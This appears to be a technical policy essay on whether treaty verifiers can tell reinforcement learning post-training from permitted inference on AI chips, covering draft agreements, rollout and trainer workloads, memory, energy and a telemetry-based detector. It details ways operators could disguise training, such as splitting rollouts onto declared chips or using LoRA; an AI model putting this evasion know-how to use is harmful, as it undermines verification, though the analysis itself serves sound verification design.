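# Telling reinforcement learning post-training from permitted inference on monitored AI chips

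## What an agreement would have to tell apart

Several proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence would let data centres keep running today's models but forbid or cap the training of stronger ones. A verifier, an outside party such as a treaty inspectorate, would have to judge whether a data centre's AI chips (the specialised processors, mostly Nvidia's, that both train and run large models) are serving a permitted model or improving it. The operator, whoever runs the chips, may want to hide training. Most training puts quite a different load on a chip from serving, but reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish because much of a run consists of the model writing text, as a permitted model also does when it answers a customer.

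### Running a model and training one

A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that combines them with an input. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. The program reads and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a string of tokens, it computes how likely each possible next token is. One run of this computation, from the input through every layer to the output, is called a forward pass. It takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token.

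Inference is the use of a model whose weights stay fixed, and it has two phases. In prefill, the chip can process the prompt's tokens in parallel because they are all available from the start, so the speed of its arithmetic is the limit. In decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before. Each step requires fetching the weights from memory again but relatively little arithmetic, so memory bandwidth limits the speed. The change from prefill to decode is visible in power use. *Training vs inference*, an online catalogue of differences between the two, quotes measurements by Esha Choukse, Brijesh Warrier and their team, who found two distinct phases in the power use of every inference model they tested, the first of them a spike.

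Training changes the weights. Like inference, it begins with a forward pass, but it then does several things that ordinary inference does not. It measures how far the output fell from some target and runs a backward pass, in which the chip works back through the layers and computes a gradient for each weight. The gradient is how much a small change in that weight would change the error. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, against two for inference. An optimizer then uses the gradients to update the weights. Common optimizers also hold two running averages per weight in memory, and chips that train one model together have to exchange gradients over a network.

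Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the weights start random and the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, using thousands of chips for weeks or months. Supervised fine-tuning works the same way but uses a much smaller set of worked examples to teach the model to imitate good answers. Both stages use text that exists before training starts, and the chips repeat a steady cycle of forward pass, backward pass and weight update.

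In reinforcement learning post-training, a model learns from scores on its own attempts rather than by copying answers it is given. It receives a task and generates an attempt, called a rollout. A program or another model scores the rollout, and an update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Chips generate rollouts by prefill and decode, just as they would for a paying user. The share of time spent generating rollouts rather than updating the model varies between runs, and the two jobs can run on different chips.

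### Proposals that allow inference and restrict training

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out an early, detailed design for checking compliance with rules on large training runs. Firmware on each chip would occasionally save a copy of the weights in the chip's memory, and the operator would keep a transcript of every training run. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and retrain portions of the runs to confirm that the transcripts lead to the saved weights. The aim was to establish that none of the sampled chips had contributed to a forbidden run. Rules could refer to total computation, the training data, or the fraction of steps that used reinforcement learning. Shavit left small-scale training out of scope, but granted that someone could do substantial harm by fine-tuning an existing large model. Shavit also acknowledged that the design depends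 on the most capable models continuing to come from very large runs.

A year later, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, still concentrated on pretraining, though they expected that agreements might one day have to cover inference or post-training. They described a system in which the operator records what its chips did and the verifier checks the records. The operator has shown compliance when the remaining unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. The verifier therefore has to do more than detect a training run, because idle or unexplained time also counts against the operator. Scher and Thiergart thought it would probably be difficult to identify the type of work from power consumption alone when the opponent is a state.

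The most explicit rule on post-training comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that argues for halting the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations on non-whole numbers) and post-training runs that use more than 10^23. Any permitted run above 10^22 FLOP would need advance approval and monitoring. Any further training of a model that predates the treaty would count as post-training. Clusters with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in declared, monitored facilities.

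The separate ceiling exists because of models already in circulation. Scher and colleagues estimated that between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and many of these have weights that anyone can download. They argued that a treaty cannot realistically stop people from running these models but can stop large modifications. A developer who starts from such a model needs compute only for the improvement, not for pretraining. Scher and colleagues put total training compute at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 and about 4 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek built on V3 largely through reinforcement learning. These figures are too heavily rounded to establish how much compute R1 added, but they suggest it was a fraction of V3's total. The post-training ceiling is lower than that, at about a thirtieth of V3's total.

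That ceiling is small compared with what a large data centre can compute. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their peak speed in a low-precision number format, need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations. At the same rate, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^23 in under three hours. A reinforcement learning run would take longer, because chips perform fewer operations per second while they decode, but the verifier would still have to detect a run that could take only a day or a weekend at an otherwise honest site.

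The treaty's definition of a training run explicitly includes reinforcement learning and depends on whether a process optimizes the model's parameters. Its drafters treat prompting as distinct because it leaves the weights unchanged. On a natural reading, the definition also covers rollouts, but it offers no method for counting operations on a chip that only generates text used to train a model on another chip.

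The draft lists several ways to check compliance: inspectors, cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, mechanisms on the chip, declarations by the operator, and reruns of declared work. It also allows limits on the speed or connections of chips to separate permitted inference from prohibited training. If none of this gives enough assurance, the chips must be switched off, so the operator would lose its permitted inference as well if a verifier could not tell it from training. Scher and colleagues considered it much easier to check that nobody is creating a new AI than to check that an existing one is doing nothing dangerous. That seems right for pretraining, but reinforcement learning on a permitted model falls somewhere between these two cases.

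Proposals from 2026 draw the line between permitted and restricted work in different places. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a scenario for a deal between the United States and China from the group behind the forecast *AI 2027*. The deal would move nearly all chips into licensed data centres that the other side's auditors may inspect. According to the commentary *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, existing systems could go on serving users while new dangerous training runs face constraints. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that centres that train frontier models would publish what they do, while centres that serve customers would stay private. The verifier would then need to rule out training at the customer-serving centres without being allowed to read their contents.

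A less restrictive agreement, described in the national security outlet War on the Rocks, would have the United States and China declare in advance every training run above a set amount of computation. Large runs could go ahead under monitoring, and the verifier would have to show that none had gone undeclared. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has proposed "pacing", in which policy would steer computing power away from automated AI research once that research passes a risk threshold, for instance towards inference and new applications. The split between training and inference does not fit this rule well, because an AI agent that does research is itself running inference. The institute reported that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity for pacing through international coordination.

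### Three questions about one chip

Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, treat the conversion of a policy goal into concrete, checkable claims as a task in its own right. For a rule that allows inference and restricts training, at least three such claims are in play, and discussions of verification often run them together:

1. Is this chip training a model, in the sense of computing gradients and updating weights?
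2. Is this chip running only the work that its operator declared?
3. Does the text this chip produces go on to train a model, at this site or elsewhere?

Suppose an operator declares that ninety chips are running an approved model on a large collection of programming problems, and they are. The model's answers then go to ten undeclared chips in another building, which score them and update a copy of the model. The ninety chips are running only declared work and are not training, but their output is being used to train a model, and they have done much of the computation for a reinforcement learning run. If the operator loads the updated weights onto the ninety chips for the next round, as reinforcement learning systems normally do, those chips still compute no gradients. However, they no longer run the approved model, and a verifier able to check the weights could detect the change. A chip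 can also violate its declaration without training anything, for example if it is secretly used to simulate the weather.

Researchers have built tools for different parts of this list. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) is about identifying the class of work on a chip from physical signals, including when the operator disguises training as inference. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) fitted a detector only to recordings of declared work and flagged whatever departed from it, so the method needs no examples of forbidden work. A detector of training has to recognise disguises that its designers may never have seen. A check against declarations avoids that problem, but it depends on the quality of the declaration and the recordings, and it cannot determine whether the declared work should be legal.

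Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) made this last distinction explicit in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They divided verification into checks on declared work and checks for undeclared work. The first kind tests whether the operator generated its models and outputs as claimed and whether they have the required properties. The second tests whether anything undeclared is happening in known or hidden data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) adopts this framework but addresses only whether the declarations are accurate and whether they cover everything a known cluster ran. It leaves open which workloads an agreement should permit and whether the declared ones comply.

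Of the three, how a chip's output is used is the hardest to determine by measuring the chip, because the output may be used in another building. Baker and colleagues' scheme addresses this indirectly. If every large collection of chips is known and all its work is accounted for, the ten chips in the example show up as undeclared work or as a hidden site. The verifier therefore needs to cover the places where training could happen, even if it can measure the ninety chips perfectly.

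### A cloud customer and a state

The value of any measurement depends on who is trying to defeat it. Shavit distinguished domestic oversight, in which a government regulates companies on its own territory, from international oversight, in which states check one another. In both settings, he assumed an operator that may gain from breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant.

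The first case is a company that rents chips from a cloud provider and controls only the software. The provider owns the building, the power supply and the network, so it can take readings that the customer cannot alter. The customer can still write software that makes training look more like inference from outside, and it can spread its work over several providers, but the measuring equipment remains accurate. A regulator can also demand records and punish offenders.

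A state that runs its own data centres also controls the equipment. The simplest readings are those that a chip reports about itself, such as power and memory use. Their main weakness, according to *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, is that software under the operator's control reads them. A probe that belongs to the verifier avoids this, if the verifier can install it and keep it safe inside the operator's building. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) instead looks for signs of activity, such as shifts in timing, that can be observed without trusted firmware or counters from the chip's maker. Protections built into the chip might eventually help, but Scher and colleagues, relying on earlier estimates, expected them to need two to five years of development before they could withstand a capable state that feared being caught.

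A state can also refuse access for reasons other than cheating. Its data centres may hold military secrets, so the draft treaty lets sensitive facilities limit foreign inspectors' access and rely more on automated checks. Each side also has reason to distrust the other's hardware, since the verifier's devices are a security risk to the operator and the verifier can't be sure of the operator's chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes one scheme that would need purpose-built verification hardware in data centres and a separate facility, trusted by both sides, for computations that keep the data private. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* aims to require less shared trust. Both sides would have to trust only analog components simple enough to inspect, and the system relies on recomputation, which means rerunning recorded work to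 see whether the outputs match. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* sets out the threat model for the same plan and assumes two states with the best hacking abilities in the world. The goal is to make evasion either very likely to be detected or too small to matter, rather than to detect every case.

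## How a reinforcement learning run uses chips

A reinforcement learning run repeats one cycle hundreds or thousands of times. Most steps also happen when a permitted model serves customers, and the few that do not can run on a separate, often smaller set of chips. What a verifier can detect therefore depends on which chips it measures and how the developer divides the work across all the chips.

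### One cycle, step by step

The cycle starts with a batch of prompts, such as mathematics problems, bugs in a software project or questions to research on the web. Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026), who carried out several training runs for *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, point out that the dataset supplies only prompts, so the system has to generate the rest of its training material. The chip processes a prompt from a dataset in the same way as a prompt from a customer.

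The model then generates rollouts, usually 8 or 16 for each prompt, by prefill and decode. Many tasks are agentic, meaning that the model acts over several turns. It writes a command, a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) executes the command, and the result comes back as new input. The chips often run the same software that companies use to serve customers, such as the open-source programs vLLM and SGLang. A permitted coding agent does all of this too. The main difference is that the reinforcement learning system stores the probability the model gave to each token it wrote, because the trainer needs those probabilities later.

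The next step is to score the outputs. For code, a test suite can do this on ordinary processors. Other tasks need a second model as a judge, which means more inference. In the run described in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a separate judge model reviewed some rollouts that had passed their automatic checks and could fail them. Companies also score the outputs of permitted models when they test them, so scoring does little to distinguish training from permitted inference.

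The system then converts scores into advantages, which measure how much better or worse a rollout did than the others for the same prompt. The usual method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. If a group has G rollouts with scores r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose two of eight attempts pass and score 1, while the other six fail and score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Many systems drop such groups. Inference has no need for advantages, but they take only a few sums per group, which any processor can do. They would leave no noticeable trace on an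 AI chip.

Some recipes also run finished rollouts through a frozen copy of the original model to compute the probability of each token. They use these probabilities to penalise the new model for drifting too far from the original. This step is a forward pass over existing text, so it closely resembles prefill.

The backward pass is the first step that ordinary inference lacks. For a rollout, it computes gradients, which measure how each weight affects the probability of each generated token. The optimizer update then changes the weights to raise those probabilities when the advantage is positive and lower them when it is negative. Inference has no optimizer update either, though the update can be very short. *FlashNext-RL* (Yao and He, 2026) describes a run in which it took 12 seconds of a cycle lasting more than 22 minutes.

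In weight synchronization, the generator receives the new weights, which it needs before it can produce rollouts with the improved model. The open-source training system described in RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026) does this after every training step by default. A serving centre loads weights when it starts up or when the company releases a new version, and it would rarely have reason to replace them every few minutes.

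### Chips that alternate and chips that specialise

In the simplest arrangement, all the chips work on the same stage. They generate a batch of rollouts, stop, train on the batch, and then generate again with the new weights. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that this leaves chips idle and makes them keep switching between generation and training, which suit different layouts.

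Most of the idle time comes from a few very long responses. *RollPacker* (2025) examined the training of a 14-billion-parameter model. Three quarters of the responses were shorter than about 1,100 tokens, but the longest reached 16,000. Chips that had finished their own responses dropped to zero utilization until the rest of the batch was done.

Sharing chips between rollouts and training is still current practice. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a system in which the two take turns on the same devices, and training interrupts the rollouts once enough samples have accumulated. Unfinished rollouts can continue later under newer weights, which avoids much of the wait for them to finish. Shared chips are easier for a verifier than separate chips, because every chip runs backward passes at some point, and a detector on any one of them would measure training if it measured for long enough.

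In a split system, generator chips produce rollouts continuously while trainer chips update the weights. The largest example here is Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters that uses 23 billion of them for each token. Reflection AI configured up to 1,920 trainer chips and 8,576 generator chips for it, so generators made up 82% of the total. Other recent runs are smaller and divide the chips in various ways. They include *Qwen-CUA* (2026), which trained a model to operate a computer.

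| Run | Parameters | Trainer chips | Generator chips | Time between updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and He | 125 billion | 8 | 24 | 22 minutes |
| Chen and colleagues | 235 billion | 64 | 192 | about 4.4 minutes |
| *Qwen-CUA* | 397 billion | 256 | 256 | about 7 minutes |
| RadixArk | 744 billion | 32 | 32 | 4.4 minutes |

The second interval follows from the reported 512 samples per update at 1.95 samples a second, and the third from the reported 1,000 updates in about five days.

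One stage can be more demanding than the other even when the chips are split equally between them. In another of the runs by Chen and colleagues, with 128 chips on each side, the trainers spent 74% of the time waiting for usable rollouts. This was partly because the tasks were too easy. The model solved 55% of the problems on every attempt, so its attempts at those problems had no training value. Across all their case studies, trainers waited between 30% and 74% of the time.

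When both stages run at once, a rollout may come from outdated weights. *DORA* (2026) gives the usual condition, which is that v(θ) − v(w) must not exceed a chosen limit K, where v(θ) is the trainer's current version and v(w) is the version that generated the rollout. *Qwen-CUA* set the limit at four updates, and Chen and colleagues allowed 16. Because of this tolerance, the chips generating rollouts don't have to pause when a backward pass starts on the training chips, so their activity need not follow the timing of training steps.

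Synchronization leaves some traces on a generator chip. Weight updates paused generation in Yao and He's run, and measured updates took 15 to 18 seconds from the first data until the generators resumed. In the Beam run, rollouts in progress continued under the new weights, but the chips had to reprocess the whole earlier conversation at the next turn, which would add a burst of prefill. These traces are weak evidence for a detector that uses short measurement windows. Synchronization takes an average of 18.6 seconds in every 1,344, so fewer than 4% of 30-second windows would overlap with one.

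The chips that generate rollouts may also serve users. *ROSE* (2026), short for "Rollout On Serving GPUs", describes a design for this. Permitted and restricted activity then share a chip and involve nearly the same computation, differing in whether the text is then used for training.

### How much of a run is generation

Developers often say that rollouts take most of the compute. The claim is usually right about time but often wrong about operations.

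In most published measurements, rollouts take up most of a run's time. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that they took 91% of the time when training a mathematics model and 84% for a coding model, with responses of up to 16,000 tokens. With responses of 32,000 tokens or more, the share passed 95%. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) reports a share of 70–80% for typical tasks. *RollPacker* reports that, on 32 Nvidia H800 chips, rollouts took about 70% of each step, training 21–23% and scoring 5–13%. All three papers propose ways to speed up rollouts, so the settings they measured may have been chosen because rollouts are slow in them.

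Other measurements are lower. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 16 Huawei chips and found that rollouts took 49% of the step, or 58% with longer chains of reasoning. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a 1.7-billion-parameter model spent 6.5 seconds of a 50.4-second step (13%) on generation and 37.1 seconds on the update. With small models and fast generation, the update can evidently take longer than generation, the reverse of the usual pattern.

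Counting operations gives a different picture. If N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, generating a token takes about 2N operations and training on one about 6N. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) adds the two up for a whole run:

operations = 2N × (tokens generated) + 6N × (tokens trained on)

If the trainer uses every generated token once, generation accounts for 25% of the operations (2N of 8N per token). A reference model adds another 2N per token, as *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) notes, which lowers generation's share to 20%. The reference pass is also forward-only, so 40% of the operations would then be of a kind that inference contains. If the trainer uses only a quarter of the tokens and there is no reference model, generation's share rises to 57%.

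The chip time needed for a given number of operations depends on utilization, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that does useful work for the model. Utilization is low during decode because memory bandwidth limits the speed. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) calculates that, at an H100's memory bandwidth, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model could be read at most 24 times a second. A single conversation would therefore run at no more than 24 tokens a second, which uses about 0.3% of the chip's peak arithmetic speed. Serving many conversations together raises utilization because each reading of the weights produces a token for every conversation. Even so, *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) puts utilization in decode at single-digit percentages.

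Take 5% for decode and 40% for training as a first guess. Generating a token then takes time in proportion to 2/0.05 = 40, and training on it takes 6/0.40 = 15. Generation occupies 40/55 of the chip time, or about 73%. If the trainer uses a quarter of the tokens, the figure becomes 160/175, about 91%. More generally, if q is the fraction of generated tokens that the trainer uses, and u is utilization,

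generation's share of chip time = 1 / (1 + 3q × u_decode / u_training)

Both first guesses for utilization seem too high, but the share depends only on the ratio of the two utilizations, so it can stay the same even if both guesses are far too high.

*Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from an H100. With one to eight conversations at a time, the chip's utilization counter averaged 9.4% for the main matrix multiplications in decode, against 92% in prefill of new prompts. They calculate that the decode reading overstates useful throughput by a factor of 8 to 64, because the hardware multiplies blocks of at least 64 rows, and with eight conversations only eight of those rows contain real work. Dividing 9.4% by 8 gives about 1.2%. For training, Chen and colleagues measured 10.5% in the run with 64 trainers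 and 192 generators.

Yao and He's run provides enough data to estimate the utilization of both trainer and generator chips in one system. Each trainer chip processed 4,737 tokens a second, at about 39 billion operations per token. That is 185 trillion operations a second, or about 8% of the peak for Nvidia's B200 chip in the 16-bit number format they used. Each generator chip produced about 710 tokens a second. At two operations for each of the 6 billion parameters in use per token, that is 8.5 trillion operations a second, or 0.4% of the peak. The generator figure leaves out prefill, which the same chips also did.

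| Source of the utilizations | Decode | Training | Generation's share of chip time, all tokens used | One token in four used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 5% | 40% | 73% | 91% |
| Siavashi and colleagues; Chen and colleagues | 1.2% | 10.5% | 75% | 92% |
| Yao and He | 0.4% | 8% | 88% | 97% |
| Equal utilization | any | same | 25% | 57% |

The second row combines different chips and models. A busy rollout system would also handle more than eight conversations at a time, so its decode utilization should be higher than that row's. The last row shows how far the result could fall. If the trainer uses every token, generation takes at least half of the chip time only when training utilization is at least three times decode utilization. The ratio must have been lower for the small model that spent 13% of its time generating.

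One token in four is a low share for the trainer to use, but it is not absurd for a run with hard tasks or strict filtering. Chen and colleagues discarded 60% of the rollouts they started, mostly because the generators launched more rollouts than necessary and stopped the slow ones. Yao and He collected an average of 1,393 rollouts per update and trained on 1,026.

The formula is also less reliable for agentic tasks, where the trainer processes prompts and tool output as well as the tokens the model generated. In Yao and He's run, the trainer processed about 36.5 million tokens per update, while the model had generated only about 23 million. The generators used roughly 81% of working chip time and the trainers 19%, but decode made up only about 16% of operations. Counting a single forward pass over everything the generators had to read raises their share of operations to around 30%.

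*Divergent Paths* (2026) reports the opposite for operations. In its baseline, which used an 8-billion-parameter agent, generation accounted for 89% of operations and training for 11%. These figures imply that the generators processed about 24 tokens for every one the trainer used, including prefill and the rollouts whose groups the system later dropped. Prefill can be large for agents because each turn resubmits the growing history. Reflection AI found that new input exceeded generated text through much of the Beam run, even though the chips could reuse stored results for more than 94% of the input.

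Generation takes most of the chip time in nearly all large runs, while its share of operations ranges from about a sixth to nine tenths. A run can therefore occupy many chips for days and still be small under a rule that sets limits in operations. The *Qwen-CUA* run used about 61,440 hours of H200 time, equal to 512 chips running for five days. At an average utilization of 10%, that would be about 2 × 10^22 operations. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would require approval for such a run, but the total is only a fifth of the draft's ceiling for post-training.

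### Memory and weight synchronization

Training requires much more memory than serving. In a common 16-bit format, each weight takes 2 bytes, so serving a 70-billion-parameter model requires 140 GB for the weights. Full training adds a 32-bit master copy of each weight and the optimizer's two running averages, which together take 12 bytes per parameter according to RadixArk. A 32-bit gradient takes another 4 bytes. With the 16-bit working copy, the total is 18 bytes per parameter, or 1,260 GB for the same model.

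LoRA (low-rank adaptation) needs far less memory than training all the weights. It leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small correction, called an adapter, to each weight matrix. For a matrix with d_in columns and d_out rows, an adapter of rank r has r × (d_in + d_out) weights instead of d_in × d_out. In a model shaped like Meta's Llama 3 70B, adapters of rank 16 on every large matrix contain about 207 million weights, or 0.3% of the model. At 18 bytes per weight, they take 3.7 GB.

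| 70-billion-parameter model | Original weights | Added training state | Total | One weight synchronization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving only | 140 GB | none | 140 GB | none |
| Full training | 140 GB | 1,120 GB | 1,260 GB | 140 GB |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 140 GB | 3.7 GB | 144 GB | 0.4 GB |

These totals omit working memory. A trainer keeps intermediate results for the backward pass, and a server stores results from each conversation so that it doesn't have to process the text again. Both can fill whatever space is left, so a verifier learns very little from seeing that a chip's memory is nearly full. Yao and He let their inference software use 86% of each chip's memory, and the trainer configurations they tested used 173 to 178 of 179 GiB.

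The training state does not have to be on the chip either. Yao and He kept theirs in the server's main memory, which let them train a 125-billion-parameter model on a single machine with eight chips. Their optimizer also saved memory because it keeps one running average for most weights instead of two. RadixArk moved optimizer state to disk and loaded it in pieces. Both ways of storing state off the chip slow the update, but they show that the nine-fold difference in the table applies to the whole machine, and the difference in the chip's own memory may be much smaller.

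Synchronization is a clearer difference, at least for full training on split chips. Yao and He's trainer sent about 260 GB to the generators after every update. In RadixArk's tests on H100 clusters, sending a 744-billion-parameter model took 58 seconds by broadcast and 8.5 seconds when many trainer chips each wrote the necessary parts directly into the generators' memory. In the 70-billion-parameter example, sending 140 GB every 4.4 minutes would average about 530 MB a second for each copy of the model on the generators. The text the model writes is much smaller. Yao and He's 24 generator chips together produced 17,100 tokens a second, which is well under a tenth of a megabyte.

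Traffic from the generator to the trainer can include much more than text. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their components. If the trainer and the generator choose different components for the same token, training becomes unstable, so some systems send a record of the choices along with the text. For Yao and He, these records came to 960 bytes per token and about 37 GB for a full batch. A customer who only wants an answer doesn't need them.

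The contrast is much smaller with other designs. A LoRA update of 0.4 GB every 4.4 minutes averages only 1.6 MB a second. RadixArk also supports sending just the bytes that have changed, which it says are a small fraction of the total after one training step. This method needs only a file system that both groups of chips can reach. If the two stages share chips, the weights do not have to cross the network between separate groups. These differences matter for proposals to limit the network bandwidth of inference chips, which a later section discusses.

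### Energy and the backward pass

Rahman and Tajdari (2026) argue in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that training is hard to hide because the backward pass makes it use three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens. An operator can change when or where this energy is used, or train less, but cannot remove the difference without giving up the weight update.

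The argument works well if "inference" means prefill. Arithmetic limits both prefill and training, and both consist mainly of large matrix multiplications over existing text, so three times the operations should take roughly three times the energy. LoRA lowers the ratio of operations to about two. The chip still carries gradients back through the frozen layers but doesn't compute gradients for the frozen weights, so training takes about 4N operations per token instead of 6N, compared with 2N for a forward pass.

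During decode, a chip's energy use is not proportional to the number of operations it performs. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) found that on an H200 the main computations of decode wait for memory at any clock speed. The chip draws power while it waits, so each token takes far more energy than its 2N operations would suggest. In Yao and He's figures, generating a token occupied a chip for 1.4 milliseconds, nearly seven times as long as the 0.2 milliseconds for training on one. Training on a token could therefore have taken more energy than generating it only if a trainer chip drew about seven times the power of a generator chip. This somewhat overstates the gap, because the generators also read input during that time, but their time per token was still about three times the trainer's when averaged over all the tokens they processed. These figures suggest that generation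 took more energy per token than training, the opposite of what one would expect from operation counts.

On a trainer chip, the argument holds only in a limited form, because using three times the energy per token does not triple the power draw. A chip near its power limit draws about the same power for forward and backward passes, but processes fewer tokens per hour when it runs backward passes. Rahman and Tajdari cite measurements from Microsoft's data centres in which inference drew less power than training, which is plausible because inference includes decode. A service that mostly reads long documents would draw power much closer to training levels. To use the factor of three, the verifier needs a trustworthy count of tokens and of how many were prefill. It could then question any chip whose energy use was too high for its declared work.

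The argument does not apply to a generator chip. The chip performs inference and runs no backward pass, so its energy per token is that of inference.

The excess for a whole run is also well below a factor of three. In Yao and He's case, the trainers' working time was about 24% of the generators' time. If both kinds of chip drew equal power, the run would use about 25% more energy than generating the same rollouts without learning from them. If the trainers drew twice as much power, it would use about 50% more. With the first-guess utilizations and one token in four used for training, the run would use only 9% more energy at equal power. An honest service's energy use could vary that much when its customers change the length of their prompts. The physical constraint applies with full strength only where the gradients are computed, and an operator with a split system can choose where that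 is.

Some published methods train a model without gradients. Evolution strategies try small random changes to the weights, score what the altered models write, and shift the weights towards the changes that did well. This takes only forward passes, so a rule or detector that defines training by gradients would miss it. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares the compute used by evolution strategies and GRPO on a model of 3 billion parameters. Evolution strategies needed 4.69 times as many rollouts, but the rollouts were shorter and each token took 2N operations instead of 10N, where N is the number of parameters. GRPO therefore used 1.2 to 1.3 times as many operations in total. This result does not establish that evolution strategies can match gradient-based training on models a hundred times larger, so it is hard to say how much the gap in detection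 matters at the frontier. The method also has to change the weights repeatedly, so any check that compares the running model with the approved one can still detect it.

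## Laboratory tests with the chip's own counters and memory traffic

Nvidia's data-centre chips already have counters that measure power, temperature and memory use, and companies read these counters to keep their machines running well. For a verifier, they are the easiest place to look for a backward pass. In June 2026 Rahman and Tajdari published a test of how much a verifier can learn from the counters, including when the operator disguises training as something else.

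The tests read nine counters once a second. Two give the share of time that the processor and the memory were busy. The others give memory in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic in each direction over PCIe, the bus that connects the chip to the rest of its server. The counters contain neither the model's weights nor the customers' text, and reading them does not slow the chip.

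### Arithmetic intensity

The simplest test would use a single ratio. Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it moves to or from memory, and it determines what limits the chip's speed:

speed = the smaller of (peak arithmetic speed) and (intensity × memory bandwidth)

A chip that decodes one conversation in a 16-bit format reads 2 bytes for each weight and does two operations with it, so its intensity is about 1 operation per byte. An H100 needs an intensity of roughly 300 before arithmetic becomes the limit, so it reaches only about 0.3% of its peak in this case. If the chip decodes fifty conversations together, it uses each weight fifty times per reading, and the intensity rises to 50 at most. Prefill of a 2,000-token prompt uses each weight 2,000 times per reading, which puts its intensity far above 300. Training also processes thousands of tokens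 per reading of the weights, so its intensity is in the same range as that of prefill.

Rahman and Tajdari measured the overlap on an H100 with 286 configurations of non-training workloads, and 101 of them (35.3%) fell within training's range of intensities. Prefill in a 32-bit format matched training almost exactly. Image classifiers entered the range as they processed more images at once, and some newer image models were already in it with a single image. Decode stayed below the range because memory traffic kept its intensity low.

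These configurations were deliberately awkward cases, so 35% is not the error rate to expect in a data centre. The language models were also small, all from the GPT-2 family of 2019. But the overlap follows from how prefill works, and a permitted service that reads long documents does a lot of prefill. A rule based on intensity alone would risk flagging that service and missing the generator chips of a reinforcement learning run, which mostly decode.

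### A detector that looks for rhythm

Rahman and Tajdari therefore looked at how the readings change over time. Ordinary training repeats the same cycle, so its power and utilization readings follow a regular pattern. Inference depends on when requests arrive, so its readings tend to be less regular.

They cut the readings into windows of 5 to 60 seconds and computed 166 features for each window. Ordinary statistics, such as the mean, the spread and the highest value, make up 117 of these, with 13 for each counter. Another 15 measure autocorrelation, which is how closely a signal matches its own earlier values, for utilization, power and memory use at delays of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 seconds. If power peaks every ten seconds, for example, its autocorrelation at ten seconds is close to 1. The remaining features include the slope of memory use, the strength of any regular cycle in power, and the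 share of time the chip is idle.

The detector is a random forest of 400 decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features and then votes on the result. It first separates AI work from everything else, such as scientific simulation or cryptocurrency mining, and then separates training from inference. It relies on the shape and rhythm of the measurements and does not receive average power, memory use or other absolute levels, because a detector that had them might simply learn how much power a particular model draws on a particular chip.

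The data came from 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop processor to the B200, with up to eight chips in one server. The average run supplied about five minutes of readings. Of these runs, 867 were training, including 421 that were disguised, and 352 were inference. The other 185 covered simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video processing and idle chips. The largest model trained had 70 billion parameters.

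For the main test, they divided the runs into five groups, fitted the detector to four and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this for each group. No run supplied windows to both sides. These are the results with 30-second windows:

| Measure | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.2% | Share of all windows classified correctly |
| Recall | 98.9% | Share of training windows flagged |
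| Precision | 97.4% | Share of flagged windows that were training |
| False-positive rate | 3.06% | Share of other windows wrongly flagged |

Shortening the windows to 5 seconds barely lowered the accuracy, to 98.15%. The choice of method mattered more. Logistic regression, which only adds up weighted features, reached 89.8%, so the combinations of features carry information.

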